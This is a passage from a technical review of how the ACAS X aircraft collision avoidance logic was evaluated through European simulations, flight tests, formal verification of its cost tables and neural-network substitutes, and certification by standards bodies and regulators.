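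Which failures count as "most likely" also depends on the pilot model. Lee and colleagues consider a fast turn combined with a fast descent very rare in practice, yet the encounter model assigned their example a probability density about 12 times that of the crossing example. The densities are hard to compare because the two encounters last for different lengths of time, but experts still had to judge which failures mattered. The researchers reported their findings to the ACAS X team while the system was in development.

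They also developed a differential version of the search, which runs ACAS X and TCAS in parallel simulations. The score rewards a near mid-air collision with ACAS X and penalizes one with TCAS, so the search favors encounters in which only ACAS X fails.

### The European evaluations

European organisations looked for the same kind of weakness in their own traffic. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 11-A1 Contextual Note* summarizes 17 computer simulations of successive versions of ACAS Xa. When every aircraft carried the version called Run 15.4, the risk of an NMAC was 16% lower than with TCAS. Alerts fell by 90% in encounters where one aircraft levelled off 1,000 feet above or below another in level flight.

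The evaluation also raised several concerns:

- Above 13,500 feet, the risk was about 1% higher than with TCAS against unequipped intruders. The cause was head-on encounters in which the intruder climbed or descended very fast through the equipped aircraft's altitude.
- Twice as many very close encounters had no RA requiring a change of flight path.
- ACAS X could reverse an advisory three times, or reverse it in a way that made the aircraft cross in altitude.
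- Crossings, strengthenings and complex sequences of advisories were more common.
- Aircraft climbing or descending slowly received more alerts when levelling off 1,000 feet from another.
- ACAS X seldom weakened its advisories, so aircraft moved further from their original altitudes.
- Level aircraft crossing 500 feet apart received no preventive RAs.

Some of these findings conflict with American results. The developers banned second reversals during the 2013 tuning, so that ban must no longer have applied in every case. Crossings were less common than with TCAS in the American recordings but more common in Europe. Differences in traffic or between versions of the logic could explain this.

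The last concern is a disagreement about what the system should do. The American developers had deliberately reduced alerts at 500 feet, but the European evaluators saw the lack of a preventive advisory as a weakness.

SESAR Joint Undertaking evaluators also noted that the extra strengthenings and crossings make the benefits of ACAS X depend more on crews following its advisories faithfully. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, the operational results might lead to a proposal to change ACAS Xa.

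EUROCONTROL later tested a version revised with a first set of changes, known as CP1. EUROCONTROL looked for measures on which ACAS X was worse than TCAS, rather than trying to prove that it was better. When crews obeyed their RAs, ACAS X reduced the risk by 16% to 24%, depending on whether intruders broadcast their positions. When one of the two crews ignored its RAs, the reduction was about 47%. The total number of RAs fell by about 60%.

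The last figure avoids a bias in the American comparisons, which mostly replayed encounters where TCAS had alerted. EUROCONTROL started with about 1.6 million encounters from radar data and kept those where at least one of the systems issued an RA in simulation. Encounters where only ACAS X alerted therefore counted against it.

ACAS X still did worse than TCAS in some respects:

| Measure | TCAS 7.1 | ACAS Xa with CP1 |
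|---|---|---|
| Very close encounters with an RA | 97% | 85% |
| RAs for slowly climbing or descending aircraft levelling off 1,000 feet from another | 1 | 6 |
| RAs against unequipped intruders without a TA at least 5 seconds earlier | 71 | 104 |

TCAS was also safer than ACAS X between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system and both crews followed its instructions. EUROCONTROL describes this difference as a tenth of the overall benefit of ACAS X. Aircraft strayed more than 300 feet from their intended paths more often with ACAS X than with TCAS, which could bring them closer to a third aircraft.

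In the first row of the table, the share of very close encounters without an RA rose from 3% to 15%, but these encounters all involved aircraft converging very slowly, and the safety simulations found no harm from the missing alerts. The second row has only seven cases, too few to support a firm conclusion. If they were separate encounters, a split at least this unfavourable to ACAS X would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The difference in the third row is unlikely to be due to chance.

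The European work is a check on the American results because it used different traffic data and a separately built simulator, but it was not fully independent because its encounter model adapted Lincoln Laboratory's design. The 2022 simulations used only two types of pilot, one who always responds on schedule and one who never responds. They left out pilots who respond late or weakly, and the earlier pilot-response experiments showed how much such pilots can affect the results. EUROCONTROL did not simulate encounters with more than two aircraft because there were too few European recordings of them to build a reliable model.

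### Pilots in a simulator

Because simulated pilots cannot report that an advisory seemed late or confusing, the SESAR programme asked airline and test pilots to respond to ACAS Xa in a real-time simulation of a flight from Paris to London and back. The pilots received 12 RAs in situations typical for a collision avoidance system. They found the advisories satisfactory, except in one situation where they thought the RA came too late.

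This exercise tested whether the advice made sense to pilots, not how often they would obey it. The pilots were probably more alert than usual, because twelve RAs in one round trip is far more than a crew would normally encounter. The exercise also used Run 14, while the unusual sequences of reversals are among the concerns about Run 15.4, so the pilots' approval does not show how crews would react to those sequences.

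### Flying the system

Flight tests check whether real equipment behaves as it does in simulation. For the first campaign, in 2013, the FAA planned to put the new logic into an existing TCAS unit and keep the old surveillance system, so that any difference in the alerts would come from the logic. FAA aircraft would fly planned encounters with intruder aircraft that had either TCAS or no collision avoidance system.

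Kochenderfer and colleagues describe two groups of encounters. In one, the aircraft were in conflict and an RA was desirable. In the other, they were following normal procedures, such as flying 500 or 1,000 feet apart, and the system should stay silent or interfere as little as possible. Engineers would record the sensor data and the pilots' comments, then run TCAS on the same data to see what it would have advised.

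Aircraft equipped with ACAS Xa flew 279 scripted encounters in two major campaigns. According to Katz and colleagues, the team used the results to check and update its simulation tools. The flights also provided pilots' opinions of the alerts and exposed several performance problems for the developers to address.

These flights could not measure collision risk. The aircraft had to remain safely separated at all times, which ruled out the most dangerous encounters. There were also far too few flights. Even if the 279 encounters had been a random sample and none had ended in an NMAC, the true probability of an NMAC could still, at 95% confidence, have been as high as 1.1%. That is about 60 times the probability found for ACAS X in the American encounter model.

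Scripted tests also cannot show how often alerts will bother crews in ordinary flying. In the operational evaluation, ACAS Xa flew across the United States for nine months and met other aircraft in unplanned encounters. It led to changes in the traffic advisory logic and adjustments to the tracking algorithms, which estimate where other aircraft are. After a similar trial in the 1980s, the developers of TCAS raised the altitude below which it does not alert.

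Real flights exposed problems with tracking, which is unsurprising because simulated sensor errors are simpler than real ones. The SESAR Joint Undertaking found that the trackers in Run 15.3 produced estimates that were more accurate than the raw measurements, but still understated the uncertainty of those estimates. The evaluators did not consider this a problem for the whole system, because the developers had tuned the alerting logic to allow for it.

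Tracking has had much less testing than the alerting logic. According to EUROCONTROL, the logic was tested over billions of simulated flight hours, while the tracking was tested on tens of thousands of hours of data, often from flight trials. EUROCONTROL also cites two recent surveillance faults in TCAS equipment that had passed careful validation. Finding and correcting them took more than a year.

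## Proving properties of the table and of smaller substitutes for it

Simulation and adaptive stress testing examine one encounter at a time. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so even billions of simulated flight hours leave infinitely many encounters untested. A mathematical proof can cover every encounter that meets stated conditions, such as the intruder flying straight and the pilot responding within three seconds, but it guarantees nothing about other encounters.

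No proof can show that ACAS X always prevents an NMAC, because two aircraft may already be too close for any manoeuvre to help. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, working with the ACAS X team, therefore asked in which situations a given advisory is safe if the pilot follows it.

### Where an advisory is safe

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, start from the least that a pilot can do and still comply. For "climb", the pilot must accelerate upwards at a quarter of g until the aircraft reaches 1,500 feet per minute, and then hold at least that rate. Let v₀ be the present vertical rate, v_f the advised rate and a the acceleration. If the pilot responds at once, the smallest possible height gain after t seconds is

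v₀t + ½at², while the aircraft is still accelerating

v_f t − (v_f − v₀)² ÷ 2a, once it has reached the advised rate

All rates are relative to the intruder, which keeps a constant speed and direction. The intruder is in the safe region for "climb" if it is more than 100 feet below this lowest path whenever the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally, since climbing harder would only increase the vertical gap.

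Suppose two aircraft are flying level and head-on, 10,000 feet apart, and closing at 800 feet per second. If the pilot responds to "Climb" at once, the own aircraft gains at least 258 feet before horizontal conflict begins about 12 seconds later. "Climb" is therefore safe if the intruder starts less than 158 feet above, because the own aircraft will be more than 100 feet above it by then.

If the pilot takes three seconds to respond and may accelerate downwards at up to a third of g in the meantime, then in the worst case the own aircraft is still 30 feet below its original altitude when the conflict begins. "Climb" is then provably safe only if the intruder is at least 130 feet below that original altitude.

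Staying silent needs a different test, because the system can still alert a second later. Silence is safe if some advisory would still be safe after that second, whatever the pilot does during it within the same acceleration limit.

Because both aircraft fly straight in the horizontal plane, Jeannin and colleagues can treat every encounter as head-on, with a narrower conflict zone. If the aircraft will pass 300 feet apart horizontally, the zone extends 400 feet each way instead of 500, since √(500² − 300²) = 400.

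The researchers wrote the model in differential dynamic logic, which can describe continuous motion and separate decisions in one formula. They proved that no NMAC can occur during any sequence of advisories if each new advisory is safe when the system issues it and the pilot complies within the assumed limits. KeYmaera, a program that checks such proofs, confirmed the theorem. The proof does not depend on the contents of the table, so it applies to every version of ACAS X. For each version, the researchers only have to check whether its advisories fall within the safe regions.

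### Comparing the safe regions with the table

The first comparison used Run 12, the version of July 2014. Jeannin and colleagues examined 4,461,600 head-on states in which the system had not yet issued an advisory, and assumed that the pilot would respond at once. The table's choice was outside the safe region in 44,306 states. The paper gives this share as 1.2%, but its counts give 1.0%. No advisory could have prevented an NMAC in 11,524 of these states, while a different advisory would have been provably safe in the other 32,782.

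The second comparison, by Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, covered every combination of grid points in Run 13's horizontal and vertical tables, apart from the recently added advisory to level off between several intruders:

| Result | Pilot responds after 3 seconds | Pilot responds at once |
|---|---|---|
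| States examined | 648,591,384,375 | 648,591,384,375 |
| Another advisory would be provably safe, but the table's choice is not | 15,160,434,734 (2.3%) | 15,639,730,729 (2.4%) |
| The table's choice is safe, or no advisory is | 633,430,949,641 (97.7%) | 632,951,653,646 (97.6%) |

The last row combines safe states with states that have no provably safe advisory, so the comparison does not prove that 97.7% of the table is safe. This may also explain why a slower pilot leads to slightly fewer counterexamples. With a delay, more states have no provably safe advisory, and the comparison does not count them as counterexamples.

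In one counterexample, the intruder is 4,000 feet ahead and 1,200 feet above, and the aircraft are closing at 180 feet per second. The own aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute and the intruder is descending at the same rate. If neither changes course, the own aircraft will be about 1,000 feet above the intruder when they meet. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". A pilot who levels off at once gains 155 feet, while the intruder descends about 1,110 feet. The two aircraft pass 67 feet apart vertically, which is an NMAC.

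The researchers traced this mainly to an inaccurate estimate of when the horizontal conflict would occur. Levelling off would make sense if the conflict were 12 seconds away, when the two aircraft would reach the same altitude, but it was 22 seconds away. In response, the developers began improving the timing estimate. They had already used simulation to find some of the problems that the Run 12 comparison showed, and planned to correct them in later versions.

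The 2.3% figure counts every grid point equally, including some that aircraft rarely reach, such as a climb of 10,000 feet per minute, so it is not a failure rate. The comparison also assumes that the pilot follows the first advisory indefinitely, so it counts as unsafe advisories that ACAS X would strengthen or reverse in time. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case assumptions produce false alarms, especially for states where ACAS X issues no advisory.

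Other simplifications could hide real problems. The proof assumes perfect measurements and an intruder that never turns or changes its vertical rate. If the intruder starts to climb, an advisory inside the safe region may still lead to an NMAC. The comparison also leaves out the online costs that ACAS X adds in flight.

It also checks only grid points, although ACAS X interpolates between them. Suppose that advisory A costs 0 at one grid point and 10 at the next, B costs 10 and 0, and C costs 4 at both. C is not the best choice at either point, but halfway between them it costs 4 while A and B cost 5, so ACAS X would choose C in a case the check never tests.

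Jeannin and colleagues discussed three ways of building the safe regions into ACAS X. The developers could add a very high cost for unsafe advisories before computing the table, add it as an online cost, or have a separate component check the final advisory and replace it if it is unsafe. The last option offers the strongest guarantee within the model's assumptions, but requires an extra decision-making component in the equipment.

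### An intruder that manoeuvres

*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* drops the assumption that the intruder never changes its vertical rate. It treats the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. The intruder may change its vertical acceleration at any time, up to a limit c, even in ways that make a collision more likely. The aim is to prove that the own aircraft's pilot always has a winning strategy, meaning a way to avoid an NMAC whatever the intruder does.

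ACAS X tracks an intruder's position and speed but not its acceleration, so the strategy has the pilot add the intruder's maximum acceleration to the usual quarter of g. If the intruder can accelerate at up to an eighth of g, the pilot accelerates at three-eighths of g. The gap then grows at least as fast as it would if the intruder flew straight, so the original safe regions still apply.

The most general version also allows the system to change its advisory later. A computer took about 23 minutes to check that proof, compared with 18 seconds for the simplest one. A separate proof covers limited changes in the intruder's horizontal motion but not later advisories.

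The earlier theorem covers every pilot who meets the minimum requirements of the advisory, but the game proof shows only that a successful response exists. A pilot who hears "Climb" is not told to pull harder in case the intruder climbs too. The guarantee also fails if the intruder can outmanoeuvre the own aircraft. The theorems state the conditions under which advice is safe, so someone would still have to check each version of the table against them.

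### Calculating probabilities for every state

These proofs do not account for how likely an NMAC is. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou instead applied probabilistic model checking to their copy of the 2011 research table. This method calculates the probability of a specified event from every state of a model.

From the worst starting state 40 seconds before horizontal conflict, the probability of an NMAC was 0.000692. Among cases in which the pilot always responded at once, the highest probability was 0.000000023, about 30,000 times lower. Late responses therefore caused almost all the NMACs in this model. In the most likely type of NMAC when the pilot responded at once, the intruder began to climb and then reduced its climb just as the own aircraft started to descend.

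The method also uncovered split advisories, in which the system alerts, cancels the alert and then alerts again. In one example, the system told a descending pilot to climb, withdrew the advice two seconds later, and then told the pilot to descend.

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou suspected that the costs encouraged this. In the 2011 report, reversing an advisory directly costs 0.01, but cancelling it for a second and then issuing the opposite one costs only 0.0099, because a second without an alert earns a small reward. Asmar's 2013 version discourages this sequence with an online cost.

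The probabilities from model checking depend on the same random-motion model used to produce the table, so any errors in that model also affect the check. Jeannin and colleagues based their proof on a separate model of flight, which makes it a more independent check. They also point out that model checking has to be repeated for every new version of the table.

### Compressing the tables for unmanned aircraft

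The horizontal tables of ACAS Xu need compressing the most. Julian, Lopez and colleagues report in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the original computation produces hundreds of gigabytes. The developers reduced this by a factor of 180 by removing states where the costs vary smoothly, but more than 2 gigabytes remained, still a lot for certified aircraft computers, which often have little memory.

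Julian and colleagues tested two ways to shrink the table further. One, "origami" compression, splits it into 25 smaller tables, one for each combination of previous and new advisory. It then merges tables that match within a set tolerance, including left-turn and right-turn tables that mirror each other.

The other method replaces the table with a neural network, a formula with about 600,000 adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these until the formula's output is close to the table's costs. The researchers compared both methods with the original in more than 1.5 million simulated encounters:

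| Version | Size | States where the best advisory changed | NMACs per 100,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | Over 2 GB | – | 15.5 | 55.5% |
| Origami, strictest tolerance | 813 MB | 0.3% | 15.5 | 55.5% |
| Origami, loosest tolerance | 173 MB | 11.6% | 15.5 | 62.6% |
| Neural network | 2.4 MB | 2.1% | 12.7 | 53.1% |

The network was about a thousandth of the table's size and performed better in these encounters. Julian and colleagues suggest that it smoothed out errors caused by using the nearest grid point. However, the encounters were mostly near misses, and the researchers caution that the network might not reduce alerts in more ordinary traffic.

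The network's main weakness is that a small error in a cost can change the advice, because the two best advisories have almost the same cost in many states. Julian and colleagues therefore trained the network with a heavier penalty for errors that favoured the wrong advisory. As a result, the network reproduced 90–94% of turn advisories, up from 72–74%.

Even then, the two best advisories or their order changed in 24% of states. This can matter when the system combines costs for several intruders or several possible positions, because the best advisory overall may be second best for each one separately.

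The overall error rate of 2.1% is also lower than the error rate for turns because most states need no alert. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* reports a similar but larger gap for a later set of 45 small networks. The five networks tested matched the table in 92% to 99% of states that needed no alert, but in only 57% to 70% of those that needed a turn. Each of the 45 networks covers one previous advisory and one range of times until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The paper does not specify whether each network was tested only within its own range. If some were tested outside it, the figures understate how well the full set performs.

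### Checking a neural network's decisions

The 45 networks became a standard test case for neural-network verification, the effort to prove that a network behaves as required for every input in a given range. Each network has six layers of 50 units. A unit passes on a positive number unchanged (active) and replaces a negative one with zero (inactive). For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network is a linear formula, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, too many to check one by one.

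The tool Reluplex checks properties of a neural network by extending the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. One property requires the network to advise a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Reluplex searches for an input that meets a property's conditions but produces the wrong advice. If no such input exists, the property holds for the whole range of inputs it covers.

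*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) describes such properties as sanity checks. A network can make a reasonable choice each second and still produce a sequence of turns that ends in a collision. A proof of safety therefore has to include how the aircraft moves after each advisory and what the network advises next.

### Following an encounter to its end

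Julian and Kochenderfer proposed a method that could help to certify such networks. It divides the possible states into small cells and works as follows:

1. Use a verification tool to find every advisory that the network could give anywhere in each cell.
2. Start with all the cells that the aircraft could occupy when the system begins to act.
3. Find every cell they could reach one second later, given those advisories and limits on how the aircraft may move.
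4. Repeat until the aircraft could reach an NMAC or the set of reachable cells stops changing.

If the set stops changing without including an NMAC, the network is safe under the stated limits. If it includes one, the result is inconclusive, because the method assumes that the network could give any of a cell's advisories at any point in that cell, and the path to the NMAC may not exist in practice.

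Because parts of ACAS X were not public, Julian and Kochenderfer built two simplified systems inspired by early versions of it. The vertical system's nine networks took up 103 kilobytes, compared with 1.22 gigabytes for the table, and matched the table's advisory in 94.9% of cases. The analysis used 653,600 cells and assumed that the intruder stayed in level flight. The network checks took about 5.5 hours of processor time.

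For ordinary climb and descent advisories, the pilot responded at once with an acceleration of 12.2 feet per second squared. The researchers then allowed the acceleration to vary around this value:

| Allowed variation (feet per second squared) | Smallest possible vertical separation when horizontal conflict begins (feet) | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 | Yes |
| 2 | 215 | Yes |
| 4 | 113 | Yes |
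| 5 | 101 | Yes |
| 6 | 12 | No |

A variation of 5 includes the quarter of g (about 8 feet per second squared) that TCAS assumes. With a three-second response delay, however, an NMAC was reachable even with no variation in acceleration, because the network could keep reversing its advice while the pilot was still following earlier instructions. The proof succeeded again when the researchers banned a second reversal, as the ACAS X developers had done during tuning.

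The horizontal system was harder to prove safe. The first proof assumed that the aircraft followed their turn rates almost exactly, with the own aircraft flying at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. After the researchers lowered the alert cost and retrained the networks, they could prove safety with turn rates that varied by 0.2 degrees per second, but the system alerted more often. They could not prove it safe when both aircraft flew at the same speed, or when position errors reached 5% of the distance between the aircraft. In general, the method cannot guarantee safety against an intruder at least as manoeuvrable as the own aircraft, because the intruder could chase it into an NMAC.

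Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, applied a related method to the 45 networks. They started from every possible collision and worked backwards one second at a time, looking for a path that began with the aircraft more than 10 nautical miles apart. They rounded the positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the networks, so that they had a finite number of inputs to test. When they could not prove the rounded system safe, they made the rounding finer until they found collisions that also occurred without rounding.

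These collisions occurred even though Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. The result is consistent with Julian and Kochenderfer's proof, which covered different networks and a slightly slower intruder. Bak and Tran allowed both aircraft a wide range of speeds, up to 1,200 feet per second. They could prove the rounded system safe under stricter limits on the own aircraft's speed.

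*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses the safe regions of Jeannin and colleagues to check neural networks that issue vertical advisories. For level flight, it proves the advice safe when the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend". It also identifies an unsafe reversal, in which a network issues an advisory to descend after one to climb.

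All of these networks are research systems. The collisions that Bak and Tran found could come from the neural-network approximation or from the early prototype table it was based on, so they are not evidence of a fault in the certified tables.

### A smaller table with the same advice

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) describes a way to shrink the tables without changing any advisory. A binary decision diagram works like a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the state. When two branches continue in the same way, the diagram stores the shared part only once. This saves a lot of space because neighbouring states usually have the same advisory. Changing the order of the questions can also shrink a diagram, in one case from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

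Each of the five horizontal tables, one for each previous advisory, takes up 944 megabytes, while the diagrams take up between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes. The neural networks for one table need about 0.5 megabytes, but engineers have proposed keeping parts of the original table for states where the networks are unreliable, which raises the total to at least 65 megabytes.

The diagrams are also fast. The researchers timed ten million lookups on a desktop computer, using one of the largest diagrams:

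| Method | Average time (microseconds) | Longest time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Original table | 123 | 7,964 |
| Neural network | 1.6 | 3,010 |
| Binary decision diagram | 0.45 | 2,640 |

On small embedded computers, the diagrams took 3 to 7 microseconds on average and the networks took 72 to 514. A version running on a programmable chip never took longer than 2.2 microseconds.

The researchers compared the diagrams' output with every entry in the tables and found no differences. A property that holds for a diagram therefore also holds for the table's advice at every grid point. They tested ten properties from the Reluplex work, and four failed in at least one of the five tables.

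The tables may still be safe despite those failures. The earlier work had checked the properties on only some of the networks, and the properties may not be suitable requirements for the whole system. But a network that satisfies a property the table fails may differ from the table it is supposed to reproduce.

The diagrams are several hundred times smaller than the full cost table, partly because they leave out the costs. The paper estimates that a table storing only the advisories would need about 94 megabytes, so the diagrams are roughly 34 to 52 times smaller than an equivalent table.

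Leaving out the costs also means that the diagrams work only with a single intruder, and that a system using them could not average costs over uncertain positions or add online costs. The researchers have not yet found a compact way to include the costs, and they expect that simply adding them would make the diagrams much larger.

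## How standards bodies and regulators approved the table

Simulations, flight tests and proofs provide evidence about the logic, but an airline can use ACAS Xa only after several organisations have accepted it. Katz and colleagues describe the chain of approval:

1. **The standard.** RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, agree the Minimum Operational Performance Standards (MOPS), to which manufacturers build and test the equipment.
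2. **The equipment order.** The FAA adopts the MOPS in a Technical Standard Order (TSO), sometimes with additions or exceptions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues a matching European order. Each manufacturer must show that its unit complies.
3. **The installation.** An applicant shows that the unit works safely in a particular type of aircraft, and receives a type certificate or a supplement to one.
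4. **International rules.** ICAO sets common requirements for the equipment and common procedures for its use. Pilots must put an RA ahead of a controller's instruction, for example, and controllers must stop directing an aircraft once its crew reports an RA.

The standards committees include regulators, manufacturers, airlines, system designers, and unions of pilots and controllers. They work by consensus, and the ACAS X team regularly presented its results to them.

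### From the first standard to European approval

The main steps for ACAS Xa were:

- **September 2018.** RTCA accepts the first edition of the standard, DO-385. The European edition, EUROCAE's *ED-256* (2018), follows in October.
- **September 2019.** EUROCAE's *MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo functionality Change 1* (2019) corrects problems found during the first implementations. It also includes changes that EASA and the FAA requested.
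- **February 2020.** The FAA's equipment order, TSO-C219, takes effect.
- **March 2022.** ICAO's governing council adopts ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022), which accepts ACAS X as an alternative to TCAS version 7.1 from 3 November.
- **June 2023.** EUROCAE's *ED-256A* (2023) replaces the first European edition. RTCA's equivalent is DO-385A.
- **2025.** The European Union changes its rules to let airliners carry ACAS Xa instead of TCAS.

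The first equipment order, TSO-C219, had little practical effect. According to *Collision Avoidance Systems*, an FAA presentation (Maggard, 2023), no manufacturer had applied for approval under it by September 2023, and EASA had never issued an equivalent. The FAA had stopped accepting new applications under its last TCAS order in March 2022, which apparently left TSO-C219 as the only order open to new designs.

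The FAA was then reviewing a replacement, TSO-C219a, designed to match a European order with the same number. The FAA's December 2024 status report listed DO-385A as the standard for TSO-C219a (FAA, 2024).

Operating rules also delayed the use of ACAS Xa in Europe. American rules require large airliners to carry TCAS or an equivalent system, and Maggard confirms that ACAS Xa qualifies. The European rule specified version 7.1 of the TCAS logic, which excluded ACAS Xa. EASA proposed changing the rule in May 2023, and Regulation 2025/343 made the change. Its recitals on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, cite ICAO's amendment and a duty to keep aviation rules up to date with technical progress. As amended, *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011) accepts either TCAS version 7.1 or ACAS Xa on turbine aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms or may carry more than 19 passengers.

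The completion date of the FAA's guidance on installation is less clear. The older circular, *Airworthiness Approval of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Systems (TCAS II)* (2017), covers only TCAS. The agency's website lists a successor, *Airworthiness Approval of Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems (ACAS)* (2024), with an issue date of 9 December 2024, but marks it inactive. The status report, dated three days later, still listed a circular for ACAS X as due in May 2025. Guidance for operators came sooner. In December 2024, NBAA (2024), the American business aviation association, reported that a revised FAA circular covered the use of both TCAS and ACAS.

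When the standards committee wrote the standard, it confirmed the existing height limits below which ACAS Xa gives no RAs, but it has since begun to reconsider them. Minutes from RTCA (2025) record a suggestion that the assessment might change after a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., in January 2025. *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop* (Rorie and Sadler, 2026) describes how NASA asked 12 pilots about lowering the limit from 900 to 500 feet on approach and from 1,100 to 400 feet on departure. Rorie and Sadler presented preliminary results to the committee in March 2026.

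### Tables and code instead of pseudocode

The TCAS standard specifies the logic in pseudocode, a structured description that engineers can read but a computer cannot run. Each manufacturer translates it into working software. Every line of the pseudocode counts as a requirement, according to *Concept of Operations for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (Castle, 2012), a planning document from the FAA's TCAS office. Because engineers could not formally verify pseudocode, they worked backwards from it to produce diagrams of the system's possible states. About 300 test cases covered those states, but not every path through the logic.

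The ACAS X standard moves most of this complexity into numerical tables. Manufacturers receive the tables together with algorithms for tracking aircraft, estimating the state and looking up the costs. According to Katz and colleagues, the standard gives these algorithms as code in Julia, a programming language for numerical work. Manufacturers can run this reference code and their own software on the same inputs and compare the results.

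The European edition has two volumes and supplementary material. The first volume sets performance requirements for the equipment. The second describes the algorithms in enough detail to determine their output, but lets manufacturers choose the programming language and hardware.

According to the text on GlobalSpec, a site that sells technical standards, manufacturers must follow all of the standard's provisions on working with other aircraft and equipment. They may replace other technical requirements if they provide evidence of equivalent performance.

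ICAO had to amend the parts of its rules that assumed TCAS-style thresholds. Its table of nominal RA warning times, from 15 to 35 seconds, now applies only to TCAS, and ACAS X has no corresponding values. Under the amendment, ACAS X may base an RA on another aircraft's broadcast position only after checking that position by interrogating the aircraft's transponder.

Some written limits remain. Both systems may reverse an RA because predicted separation is inadequate, but only once per encounter with the same intruder. European evaluators had found that an earlier version of ACAS X could reverse an RA three times.

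The amendment also loosened one requirement for both systems. For modern transponders, the permitted probability that a tracked aircraft does not match a real one rose from one in a million to one in a thousand.

### Is the logic good, and does the box reproduce it?

The approval process has to answer two separate questions, which Castle distinguishes as validation and verification:

| | Validation | Verification |
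|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the logic good? | Does this unit reproduce the logic? |
| Who answers it | The developers, outside evaluators and standards committees | Each manufacturer |
| Main evidence | Simulations, reviews of encounters, flight trials | Checks of the table, the code and the whole unit |
| Example of a fault | The table advises a climb that leads to an NMAC | The unit reads the wrong entry |

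A unit can pass every verification test and still give bad advice if the standard logic gives the same advice. A good table also offers no protection if the unit loads it incorrectly.

The FAA's 2012 plan has four kinds of verification test. Integrity tests check that the unit loads the table without corruption and keeps it intact. Coverage tests check that every line of code has been run during testing. Unit tests check individual modules, such as the state estimator, against the mathematics. The fourth kind runs the whole system through a set of complete encounters, larger than the set for TCAS.

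The integrity tests matter most for a system that relies on a table, because a small error in the table can change when the system alerts. In the encounter described earlier, "descend" had an expected cost of 0.044 and waiting had a cost of 0.046, so adding 0.003 to the first figure would have delayed the alert. A test encounter would reveal such an error only if it used the corrupted entries. Running every line of code would not help much either, since the lookup code is short and a few tests could run all of it while reading only a tiny part of the table.

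Engineers usually detect corruption with a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file. If the loaded table's checksum matches the original's, the two tables are almost certainly identical, but a match does not show that the original entries were sensible.

The separation should also make updates easier. If developers change only the costs in the table, Castle expects manufacturers to repeat the existing verification tests without designing new ones. A change to the code that runs in flight may require new tests. Both kinds of change require the same validation work.

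Judging by the first revision, this saving does not make the whole process fast. An agenda from RTCA (2021) shows that the committee was already scheduling Change Proposal 1, the set of changes that EUROCONTROL later tested, in June 2020. EUROCONTROL published its validation report in September 2022. Two sets of minutes from RTCA (2023) show that the committee met that November to settle the scope of the revised standard and again in March 2023 to consider approving it. EUROCAE published its edition that June.

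That is three years from the agenda to publication, compared with nearly six for TCAS version 7.1. The comparison is rough because the revision combined several proposals and the TCAS figure includes development time.

### What the software rules require of a table

Regulators judge aircraft software against a standard called DO-178C. It has five levels based on how much harm a failure could cause, from A (the most) to E (the least). Levels closer to A require more thorough checks and more independence between the people who write the software and those who verify it.

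TSO-C219 classifies an incorrect or missing RA as a hazardous failure, the second most serious category, and a false RA as a major one. Maggard explains that if a software fault could cause an incorrect or missing RA without warning the crew, the manufacturer must develop that software to Level B.

This is stricter than the TCAS orders, which listed only the loss of the alerting function as a failure. The FAA revised its approach after accidents such as a 2006 collision over Brazil, in which the crew of an Embraer jet had not noticed that their transponder and TCAS were not working. Some applicants still rated an unannounced loss of TCAS as minor or as having no effect on safety. The FAA lets such failures be somewhat more frequent than usual for their category, because pilots and controllers may still prevent a collision, but it does not let applicants put them in a milder category.

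These categories cover equipment faults, not the quality of the logic. The FAA defines a missing RA as one that comes late or not at all when a threat is present. But by design, the ACAS X table omits some alerts that TCAS would give, so a manufacturer can judge whether its unit has missed an RA only by comparing the unit with the standard logic.

DO-178C also has rules for data that a program reads from a separate file. It uses the term "parameter data item" for data that changes how software behaves without changing the program itself. The ACAS X table fits this description if a manufacturer stores it separately. The rules then work as follows:

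- The data has the same software level as the program that uses it.
- The manufacturer checks that the file has the specified structure and that every value in it is correct.
- Verification must cover every element of the file.
- If the manufacturer wants to verify the program and the data separately, it must show that the program can handle any file with the permitted structure.

Under the software rules, a value is correct if it matches the requirements. For ACAS X, the natural requirement is the number in the published table, so a manufacturer can verify a cost of 0.044 without knowing why it is not 0.050. The rules thoroughly cover copying the table, but leave the committees to judge the quality of its advice.

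### The evidence for the logic

The committees had to judge logic that nobody could review line by line. In their 2010 report, Kochenderfer and colleagues had considered having engineers write new pseudocode by hand to imitate the optimized policy. That pseudocode could have been certified in the usual way, but it would have performed worse than the table and taken longer to develop. The other option was to certify the table directly. The developers expected this to require the same simulations and flight tests as before, plus confidence in the method that produced the table.

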